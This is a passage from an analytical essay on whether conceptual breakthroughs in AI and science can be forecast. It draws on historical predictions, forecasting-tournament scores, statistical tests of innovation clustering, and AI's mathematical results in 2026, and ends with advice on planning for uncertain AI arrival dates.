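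The historian Lisa Jardine points out in *A Point of View* that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one, he had the idea as soon as he read the newspaper report. In the other, he thought about the problem for weeks and solved it in early October. The popular version, in which he proved Rutherford wrong within a day, matches the first account, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, the day of the report. Jardine finds October more plausible, partly because of the cold, but calls this surmise.

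Rutherford's forecast was also better than its reputation. According to the physics blog Backreaction, in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing atoms bombarded with protons from an accelerator, which really is a hopeless way to produce power. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work better and played down atomic energy on purpose because he feared a new weapon. If so, the remark wasn't an honest forecast. However, a 1923 newspaper report, *The Power of the Atom*, already describes him as doubtful, and nobody discovered the neutron until 1932, so at least some of his doubt was probably sincere.

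Szilard had a concept but no way to use it. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government account, explains that somebody still had to find an element that gave off more than one neutron for each one it absorbed. Physicists learned only at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms split, and the first chain reaction came on 2 December 1942. A reader of *The Times* who believed Rutherford would have been proved wrong about the idea within weeks, but about the technology only after nine years.

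Wilbur Wright's mistake is better evidence, because he was forecasting his own work. In a November 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in Aviation Quotations, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account, in which Wilbur said he had predicted that people would fly someday but not "within our lifetime". He was 34 in 1901, so the two versions roughly agree. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, but it seems to have grown as the story was retold.

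The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, and according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission they went home pessimistic. That autumn they tested small wings in a home-made wind tunnel and found serious errors in the published tables of air pressure. Wilbur had based his forecast partly on bad data, which he discovered only because he kept working.

Wilbur told his Paris audience that the shock had made him refrain from all prediction ever since. But in January of that year he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute, defending his view that an independent solution of the flying problem was still at least five years away (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). That same month, the French aviator Henri Farman won a prize for flying a circle of more than a kilometre. Whether Farman's flight proved Wilbur wrong again depends on what counts as a solution.

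### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues from cases like these that an expert who says something is fifty years away often means "I don't see how to do it". That thought feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before, so it can't be used to estimate how long is left.

Yudkowsky adds that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. In the last few months before his chain reaction, the physicist Enrico Fermi could see that it was close, but a physicist outside the project could not. Tools also improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a graduate student could now do in a week anything the whole field could do then with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. Experts who judge by how hard their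 work feels today will therefore tend to expect too long a wait.

Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One suggested that a robot could not empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI scored 50–60% on these at the time, and the panellist was confident that it would not reach 80–90%. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%.

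The title comes from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing, because each student saw the others staying calm. With a fire alarm, everybody knows that it is acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky thinks no result in AI can have the same effect, because people can always argue that the task was easier than it looked. He thinks the best forecasters probably said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" whether a breakthrough was decades or one day away.

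A commenter on the essay compares the wait for a new idea to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. If the wait is memoryless, even a perfectly informed forecaster gets no warning. The experts in the old stories could therefore have had no warning either because experts are bad at forecasting or because there were no signs to see.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was an unusual test of this argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that over three decades people had named this result in advance, more often than any other, as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a huge amount of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon. The essay had led readers not to expect a sign that many people had chosen beforehand, but the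 proof was one. Yudkowsky still took it as a warning of something "unpredictably immediate" and didn't give a date.

### How people choose the stories

The old stories are famous because the forecasts failed. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* lists Wilbur's forecast of fifty years and a 1903 *New York Times* editorial that suggested one to ten million years. Few people would read a list of forecasts that were roughly right. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was.

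Nobody knows how often experts get no warning. To find out, historians would need to collect all the confident forecasts of long waits, including those that held up. Suppose 1,000 experts had each said that a different technology was fifty years off, and 20 of those technologies arrived within five. Those 20 forecasts would supply plenty of quotations from experts who were wrong, although 98% of the experts had been right about the next five years.

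Experts who were too optimistic are also easy to find. In his letter to Chanute, Wilbur recalled three rivals predicting that somebody in France would surpass the Wrights within three months. Two years later, nobody had done so. These stories show that a leading expert can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but they can't show whether this is typical.

### The measured record

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made an early attempt at a systematic record in 2012, when they analysed 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which people often cite as evidence that forecasters just pick a date that is a comfortable distance away. Katja Grace later traced their other well-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and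 Sotala agreed.

The 20-year pattern is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. If the wait is memoryless, each generation should expect the same remaining time. With a median wait of 20 years throughout, the chance of no human-level AI between 1950 and 2012 would still have been about 12%. This makes the forecasts look too optimistic but doesn't show that they were unreasonable.

The Forecasting Research Institute has better data, because it recorded probabilities before anyone knew the outcomes. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

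| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Neither group seems to underestimate technology in general, since both were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

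Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, as the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so it can't show whose long-range views to trust.

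The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades those from the previous year. Few people grade their own forecasts in public. But many of the predictions are about products, companies and regulation (one was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten), and Benaich's team both chooses the predictions and grades them.

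### Mathematicians in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write papers as good as the best of 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt would win $250 or lose $750. Those stakes made sense only if he gave AI less than a 25% chance. Later in 2025, after AI had won olympiad gold, he asked whether this put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (Willison, 2025).

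By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet, according to a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, after OpenAI published ten new results, although AI had not yet met the bet's terms. He told Be Giant that in 2025 he had seen that the models knew an enormous amount but lacked certain abilities that mathematicians have. AI gained some of those abilities more easily than he expected, he said, and its knowledge made up for the lack of others, which he had wrongly thought necessary.

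Expectations about the hardest problems changed even faster. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* still said the remaining Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

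Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people applies here. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude on the proof, says it was finished on 16 November. The public heard on the 20th. During those four days, forecasters still expected a solution to be about nine years away.

There had been a public warning, though, because AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis in October. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that somebody asked him, on the evening before the news, whether a full proof would take several more years. He cited the October result and replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Public evidence had shifted his view in the right direction, although he didn't predict the proof.

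After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the market price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose within a week from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and the proof has little direct bearing on it. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low and that the jump was an overreaction. The size of the jump suggests that traders had no stable view of how hard the problem is for AI.

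Not every forecaster underestimated the pace of progress. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author by 2026, and according to The Decoder he was right. In 2000 Timothy Gowers expected a short golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics, before they became good enough at proofs to transform the subject within the century. Quoting only Litt and Metaculus creates the same selection problem as the stories about Rutherford and Wright.

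### Known tests and new ideas

Nearly all the forecasts in this record are about targets that people could already describe, such as the olympiad, the benchmarks and the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters can misjudge when such a target will be reached because existing methods improve faster than they expected, or because somebody finds a new method. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, between the tournament and the gold medal. The superforecasters may have underestimated scaling, failed to anticipate a landmark idea, or both. Readers can't tell which from the published probabilities, because these concern only the scores.

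Hardly anyone forecasts the ideas themselves, so there is almost no record to grade. Nobody seems to have forecast any of the landmarks in Alexander's table with a date and a probability. Alexander's 25% chance of another breakthrough as big as the LLM within three years can't be marked wrong before 2029.

The Riemann proof comes closest, since it needed new mathematics. Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that the proof combined two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was already new and surprising there, and that the work took about six weeks from the first announcement in October. But Riemann had stated the goal in 1859 and a computer could check each attempt, whereas nobody has written down an equivalent goal for the transformer's successor.

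The tournament results may make ideas look easier to forecast than they are. One of the best methods in the tournament was extending the trend, which works for a benchmark because its score changes over time. This method can't be used for a missing idea because there is no score to extend.

### What a wide forecast is good for

Probabilities are still useful even if nobody can forecast the date of a new idea. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. A calibrated forecast can cover a wide range of dates and still conflict with what some people believe. In the example with a known mean wait of 15 years, there is a 23% chance that the idea comes within four years and a 14% chance that it takes more than 30, so anyone who is sure of either outcome is overconfident.

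Yudkowsky counts Fermi among the experts who failed to see what was coming, because in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, tells how he got to that number. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he thought of the idea, Fermi replied "Nuts!", then explained that he meant a remote possibility, and finally put it at 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. The chain reaction worked, but one success can't show that the figure was wrong, because events with a 10% chance do happen. The figure was also more useful than "Nuts!", because it gave Rabi a specific estimate to dispute.

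To show that someone can do better than a wide forecast, organisers would have to compare that person with a rival who knows only how often ideas have arrived in the past. They could ask both about many possible ideas, each defined by a threshold fixed in advance, such as reaching a given accuracy with a tenth of the compute. Suppose a fifth of these ideas arrive within three years. The rival gives each idea a 20% chance. The skilled forecaster can tell the half that have a 35% chance from the half that have a 5% chance.

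A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

- The rival's expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.160.
- The skilled forecaster's is 0.2275 on the promising half and 0.0475 on the rest, an average of 0.1375.

The expected lead is 0.0225 per question, but the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Averaging over n independent questions divides this by √n, so the lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 100 questions, of which about 20 would end in a breakthrough.

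Alexander's table has six entries covering about seventy years. At that rate, a test of forecasts of ideas as large as the transformer would take more than two centuries. Organisers could finish sooner by including much smaller ideas, such as the Muon training method, but they would have to show that people who can forecast when small ideas will arrive can also do so for large ones.

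## What the dates of past discoveries show

The five views imply different things about past discoveries, so the record should fit some better than others. They differ mainly on how discoveries are spaced in time, what happens when more people or machines join the search, and whether anyone could have predicted the discoveries.

| View | Spacing of discoveries | Response to more effort | Warning signs |
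|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs arrive at random | Irregular, with some close together by luck | Twice as many attempts give twice the rate | None |
| They come when their preconditions are ready | Long gaps, then several close together once a new tool or resource exists | Little at first, then a lot | Growth in compute and data, or rival groups close to the same result |
| A countable number is missing | Random gaps between single ideas, but a fairly regular total if many are needed | Faster if people can look for several ideas at once | The list of missing ideas gets shorter |
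| AI will raise the rate | Gaps that shrink over time | AI's attempts add to people's and grow with each advance | A rising rate, clear only after several ideas |
| Nobody can date them | No pattern that reliably continues | Unpredictable | None that outsiders would recognise beforehand |

The spacing of discoveries alone can't distinguish all five views. For example, random arrival also produces shrinking gaps if the number of researchers keeps growing. But some versions of these views are strong enough to test.

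### Counts that vary too much

In a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. Suppose two countries each produce 20 inventions in ten years:

- Country A: 3, 1, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 4, 3, 0
- Country B: 0, 0, 7, 1, 0, 0, 6, 5, 1, 0

Countries A and B both average two a year. Country A's counts have a variance of 2.0, which is what a Poisson process would give on average. Country B's counts have a variance of 7.2, so they are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than expected from a Poisson process.

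Overdispersion can arise because the rate changes. If the rate is one invention a year in half of the years and three in the others, the mean is 2 but the variance is 3, of which 2 comes from luck and 1 from the changing rate. Overdispersion can also be an artefact of how inventions are recorded. If a historian enters every invention three times, the mean triples but the variance rises ninefold, so the inventions look clustered even if they came at random.

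### Waves of innovation

Economists have run this kind of test on lists of "basic innovations", radical new products and processes such as the railway. Their interest goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1939 that industrial economies grow in waves of about 50 years, each led by radical innovations. Kleinknecht (1987) points out in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* that the innovations would have to bunch together in time to produce waves in a whole economy.

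In 1975 Gerhard Mensch reported that innovations, the first commercial uses of inventions, came in narrow clusters during the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. He reasoned that companies neglect radical technologies while the old ones still make money, and turn to them only when profits fall. Scott Alexander similarly argues that AI laboratories have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while scaling works. But Mensch took his cases from a book that was not meant to be a representative sample. He also found that inventions, the ideas themselves, came more randomly than innovations, and inventions matter more for forecasting conceptual breakthroughs.

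Kleinknecht agreed with the critics that Mensch's narrow clusters were wrong, but argued for broader waves after the middle of the 19th century. One of the lists he used, by Heinz-Dieter Haustein and Erich Neuwirth, gives these figures (the variances and ratios follow from Kleinknecht's standard deviations):

| Period | Innovations per year | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
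| 1881–1901 | 1.76 | 2.89 | 1.64 |
| 1901–1927 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1927–1962 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| 1962–1972 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 0.96 |

The ratio is about 1.3 over the whole span. There is little sign of clustering within the periods, since a Poisson process would vary at least this much about one time in seven. The case for waves therefore depends on differences between periods. By Kleinknecht's test, each of the first three changes had only about a 2% probability of arising by chance.

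Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, objects that the test assumes normally distributed data, which yearly counts near zero are not. Kleinknecht's main evidence was also a pooled list in which some innovations counted two or three times. That doesn't affect the table above, which comes from a single list, but a further objection does. Anyone who divides a random series into good and bad stretches may simply be finding the lucky and unlucky ones. Kleinknecht took the periods from economic history, which helps, but then moved them 12 years earlier on the theory that innovation leads growth. (Shifts of 10 or 15 years gave similar results.)

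### The Poisson regressions

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) tried to avoid these problems. They combined two earlier lists, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date given. Their series covers 1764 to 1976 and has between zero and eight innovations a year.

Their method, Poisson regression, lets the arrival rate change smoothly over time. In a simple version, the logarithm of the rate is a + b × t + c × t², where t is the year, and the computer finds the values of a, b and c that make the observed counts most probable. Allowing for a changing rate is necessary because a trend by itself causes overdispersion. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) uses the same series and fits a trend of about 1% a year, so the rate rises from roughly 0.3 innovations a year in 1764 to 2.7 in 1976. A Poisson process with that trend would appear to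 have a variance about 40% above its mean if the trend were ignored.

Silverberg and Verspagen then compared the Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the rate also varies at random around its trend. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better than even Poisson models with more complicated trends, so major innovations did cluster. But the clusters had no regular period, and Silverberg reports that tests for persistence found no evidence that one rich year made the next more likely to be rich.

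These results are hard to use for forecasting. Clustering makes empty years more common. With a mean of two innovations a year, a Poisson process leaves 14% of years empty, while a negative binomial process with the same mean and twice the variance leaves 25% empty. But if the clusters are random, a forecaster in the middle of one can't conclude that more innovations are about to follow.

De Groot and Franses disagree about the cycles. They tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years and concluded that the data contain the five that fitted best (5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years). Two of the five were not statistically significant in the joint model. The significance of the others is hard to judge, because some of the 66 candidates will fit well by luck and the model does not account for random clustering. They also remark that the lengths are close to Fibonacci numbers, which is probably a coincidence.

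An apparent very long cycle may only reflect the length of the record. Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, notes that some irregular series fluctuate on every time scale, and that their strongest apparent cycle is about half as long as the record. Economists with 100 to 150 years of statistics have kept finding cycles of 50 to 60 years.

The best of these tests supports a modified version of random arrival, with a slowly rising rate and unpredictable bursts. Such bursts would also occur under a maturation view in which new tools arrive at irregular times. Silverberg describes a roughly similar model in which technologies are connected and clusters form without any long economic wave. More radical innovations cluster more, so conceptual breakthroughs should come less evenly than routine improvements.

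The dates show more clearly that basic innovations, at least as the people who compiled the lists judged them, did not increase in proportion to the number of researchers. The rate of innovation rose about ninefold in two centuries, while the number of scientists and engineers must have grown far more.

### How often technology jumps

The innovation counts give a minor success the same weight as a revolution. AI Impacts studied size instead, by looking for advances that took a technology far above its previous trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record usually rises by one unit a year and a new design raises it by 30, that is a 30-year jump.

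AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump, many from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It reports results for 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. The 88 jumps came from 63 events. Most of the events were not clear departures from the earlier trend. Grace (2020) counts ten that clearly added more than a century of progress at once, and another five that clearly added between ten and a hundred years.

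The researchers looked for jumps, so ordinary trends probably have fewer. They also left out measures that start from zero, such as the number of flying machines in the world, which rises by an infinite number of years' progress when somebody builds the first. That rule is sensible for studying trends, but it excludes one effect a conceptual breakthrough can have, which is to make something possible for the first time.

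AI Impacts also considers the argument that intelligence might have a simple core, so that a single insight would produce a huge jump. It replies that people have invented many simple things and that large jumps are still rare. This is a fair reason to give an abrupt jump a low probability without specific evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about when ideas will arrive. A great idea can start out no better than what it will replace and then improve year by year, so that performance doesn't jump in the year of discovery. This can happen when an idea's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

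### Six landmarks in AI

One could run the same tests on Alexander's list of landmarks. If the 1950s entry counts as 1955, the gaps between landmarks are 12, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, which looks like acceleration.

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, each of the five later dates is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1955 and 2026, so their average should be around 1990, with a standard deviation of about nine years. The actual average is 2008, and a constant rate would produce an average that late or later only 3% of the time. But this result depends a lot on which breakthroughs are on the list.

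| Version of the list | Average date | Chance of an average that late at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's dates | 2008 | 3% |
| The same ideas, with human feedback dated 2017 and chain of thought 2022 | 2007 | 4% |
| Alexander's dates plus backpropagation (1986) and the LSTM (1997) | 2003 | 5% |
| Alexander's dates without the two latest entries | 1998 | 27% |

Genewein and colleagues do not consider reasoning a paradigm shift. If training on human feedback is also excluded, almost no evidence of acceleration remains. Recent ideas are also more likely to appear on any such list, because people have not had time to forget them. A list from 1985 would probably have included expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which few people would now call a landmark on the way to AGI.

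With a sample this small, a test would also miss most real changes in the rate. If the rate had grown by 1% a year, as it did for basic innovations, a test on five dates that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would detect the growth only about one time in nine. If the rate had grown by 4% a year, making it about sixteen times as high by 2026, the test would still miss the growth about half the time. According to Li and colleagues' detection formula, five gaps would be enough to detect a change only if each idea raised the rate by about two thirds, even for an observer who knew the starting rate.

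The dates are therefore consistent with both a constant rate and a moderately rising one, but they are evidence against a much steeper rise. If the number of AI researchers had grown by 11% a year since 1955, and the rate had grown in proportion, nearly all the landmarks should be very recent, and the chance that even one of the five would have arrived by 1967 is less than 1%. Either ideas have become harder to find, or the 1967 entry met a lower standard than the later ones.

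### The survival of mathematical conjectures

Mathematics offers a better test because a problem is written down on a known date, it doesn't change, and it is usually clear when someone has solved it. Bergal suggests that solution times in mathematics may help set a starting estimate of how long open theoretical problems in AI will take to solve, to the extent that the two kinds of problem are alike.

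Bergal's survival curve uses the Kaplan–Meier method to account for conjectures that are still open, because leaving them out would make problems look easier than they are. Suppose a researcher follows ten conjectures. If mathematicians solve one after 30 years, the curve falls to 90%. Two others are still open but only 40 years old, so they leave the sample at 40 years without counting as solved. If mathematicians then solve one of the remaining seven after 50 years, the curve falls by one seventh of its value, to 77%.

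The exponential fit has a half-life of 117 years and an arrival rate of about 0.6% a year. It leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the survival curve reaches zero there and the spreadsheet's formula couldn't handle a zero.

A constant rate is surprising, because the easy problems should be solved first, leaving harder ones that take longer. Growth in the number of mathematicians may roughly cancel this effect, as Alexander supposes for AI research, or biases in the sample may hide both effects. People remember solved conjectures more readily, which makes solutions look too quick, but very hard problems are more famous, which makes solutions look too slow.

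The Millennium Prize Problems provide a small independent check. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems in 2000. At a rate of 0.6% per problem per year, we would expect mathematicians to have solved about one of them by the end of 2025. They had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

### What AI did in 2026

The record then changed within about six months. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom recount in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came in September, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November.

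The last two are Millennium problems. If each of the six open problems had a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026, the chance that at least two would be solved was about 1 in 2,000. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result allows an external force on the fluid, and Li and colleagues note that the version without such a force remains open, although the Clay Institute described the prize problem as apparently settled. If that result is excluded, the Riemann proof alone is only moderate evidence against the old rate, because the chance that at least one of the six would be solved in a given year was about 3.5%.

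Even forecasters who expected fast progress underestimated it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. At the earlier rate of solutions, the chance would have been below 1%.

Famous successes are a poor basis for estimating a rate. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes and keep quiet about its failures, which leaves the number of attempts unknown. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful because the number of attempts is roughly known. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The release contained 722 manuscripts, which belonged to 372 families of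 related results.

If all 372 were solutions, the model solved 9.3% of the 4,000 problems. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would need about 16 and a half years to solve that share. They would solve about 24 in one year, so the release contains 16 times as many results as an ordinary year.

That comparison needs several corrections. Some of the 372 are progress on a problem rather than a solution. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and only some of the rest had computer-checkable proofs at the time of the release. The 4,000 problems are also less famous than the conjectures in Bergal's sample, and many may have been easier or may have stayed open only because few people had tried them. The table shows how much these corrections could change the answer. The shares and the shorter half-lives are invented. The answer also depends on how long the work took,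 so the last two columns treat the release first as a year's output and then as a month's.

| Share that are full solutions | Half-life of such problems without AI | Ratio to the old rate, if a year's work | Ratio, if a month's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 117 years | 16 | 190 |
| Half | 117 years | 8 | 94 |
| All | 30 years | 4 | 48 |
| Half | 30 years | 2 | 24 |
| A quarter | 15 years | 0.5 | 6 |

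The release looks ordinary only in the bottom row, and only if it represents a whole year's work. With Bergal's half-life, the old rate could account for a year's worth of results only if no more than 1 in 16 of the 372 were real solutions. A large increase in the rate is by far the most likely explanation, but the figure of 16 is uncertain in both directions. OpenAI might have picked problems that its model had a good chance of solving, which would make the true increase smaller. But problems that people have failed to solve for years should be harder than average, which would make it larger.

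### Erdős problems

A public website tracks the hundreds of problems that Erdős posed. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems without human help, for a few hundred dollars per problem. At Bergal's rate, about two of the 353 would be solved in a year, and the chance of nine or more would be roughly 1 in 3,000. The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

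Results on harder problems were more modest. In August 2026 the website still listed 652 Erdős problems as open. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of them for their interest and difficulty, and Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski gave each of five AI models $300 per problem. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two, and the other four solved none. Two out of 68 is more than the old rate would give in a year, but the difference is small enough that it could be luck.

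These problems are also an unusual sample. Many of AI's best-known mathematical successes have been answers to Erdős's questions, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians trying to work out what sets his problems apart before drawing conclusions about the rest of the field. Even Chaudhuri's two samples had very different success rates, 2.5% and 8.9%.

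The set of 68 may become more informative later. When a new kind of solver works through a backlog of old problems, it will quickly solve those within its reach. The survival curve then drops sharply once and could continue at its old slope. If the rate has risen, solutions should keep coming after the easy problems are gone. Repeated tests of new models on the same fixed problems, with the same budget, could distinguish these two possibilities, which a single release can't do.

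### Was it AI, or was the time right?

The view that AI raises the rate fits the 2026 jump better than the other views do, at least in mathematics. But the random-arrival view can also account for the jump, because an AI system that tries 4,000 problems makes a very large number of attempts. The yearly rate rose a lot, possibly without any increase in the chance that a serious attempt succeeds. The results do contradict the assumption that the yearly rate stays the same regardless of effort, which people usually make when they apply Bergal's curve.

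Some evidence also supports maturation. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months before. Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking it. If the chance of a proof were a constant 0.6% a year, a human proof would be very unlikely to arrive in the same year as the AI-assisted one. If the draft is correct, this will be a multiple discovery, and the most likely explanation is that the ideas needed for a proof had recently come within reach. AI would then have brought the proof forward by months or a few years. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were also working on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution, but Alpöge works at Anthropic, so that race is weaker evidence of what people would have done without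 AI.

The bulk results are harder to explain in this way, because hundreds of unrelated problems are unlikely to have become solvable by human mathematicians in the same month. The problems had a new solver in common, which is itself a kind of precondition.

### Solving problems and inventing concepts

A forecaster of conceptual breakthroughs in AI needs to know whether any of this applies to producing new ideas as well as answering posed questions. Some problems hardly require new concepts. For example, Alpöge and Claude needed one counterexample to refute the Jacobian conjecture, and a good search can find an example without leading to a new theory.

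In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a solution requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that standard, the proof should contain at least one real idea. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relays Alpöge's account that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On this account, Claude contributed to an idea, but a person chose the direction.

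Nobody yet knows how much of the proof other people can use. It consists of 17 million lines of code that several proof-checking programs have verified. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). A concept becomes valuable when people or other AI systems apply it elsewhere, as engineers did with the transformer after its success in translation. The proof will be good evidence that AI can help to produce new concepts if mathematicians extract a method from it and use that method to settle other questions, and weaker evidence if they don't.

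Testing a new idea for training AI can also cost more than attempting a formal proof. At $300 a problem, 4,000 proof attempts cost $1.2 million, and a computer can check each proof. The value of a training idea may become clear only in a large, expensive run, so nobody can try thousands of them at full scale.

Some AI research does resemble posed problems, such as making a given small model train faster, where the target is fixed and testing takes little compute. The mathematical results give good reason to expect AI to speed up that kind of work. Williams thinks the ability needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, but notes that making AI more capable involves similar mathematical optimisation. If so, AI could find many useful improvements to existing methods well before it finds an idea that changes which problems researchers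 work on.

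## How to plan when the date may be next year or decades away

Governments, charities and people choosing careers have to plan before anybody knows when transformative AI will arrive. In a 2026 Forethought essay mainly about this problem, Toby Ord recommends planning for the whole range of credible dates. This means taking precautions against an early arrival and also starting some work that will bring benefits only after several years.

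### Planning for a range of dates

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 by US presidential term, to show how much a single date leaves out.

| Presidential term | Chance that the AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| The current one, to January 2029 | 28% |
| The next, 2029–2033 | 35% |
| The one after that, 2033–2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. A policy that depends on the officials now in office has a 72% chance of mattering only after they have left. Kokotajlo's group has since given the early years more probability but has not ruled out a long wait.

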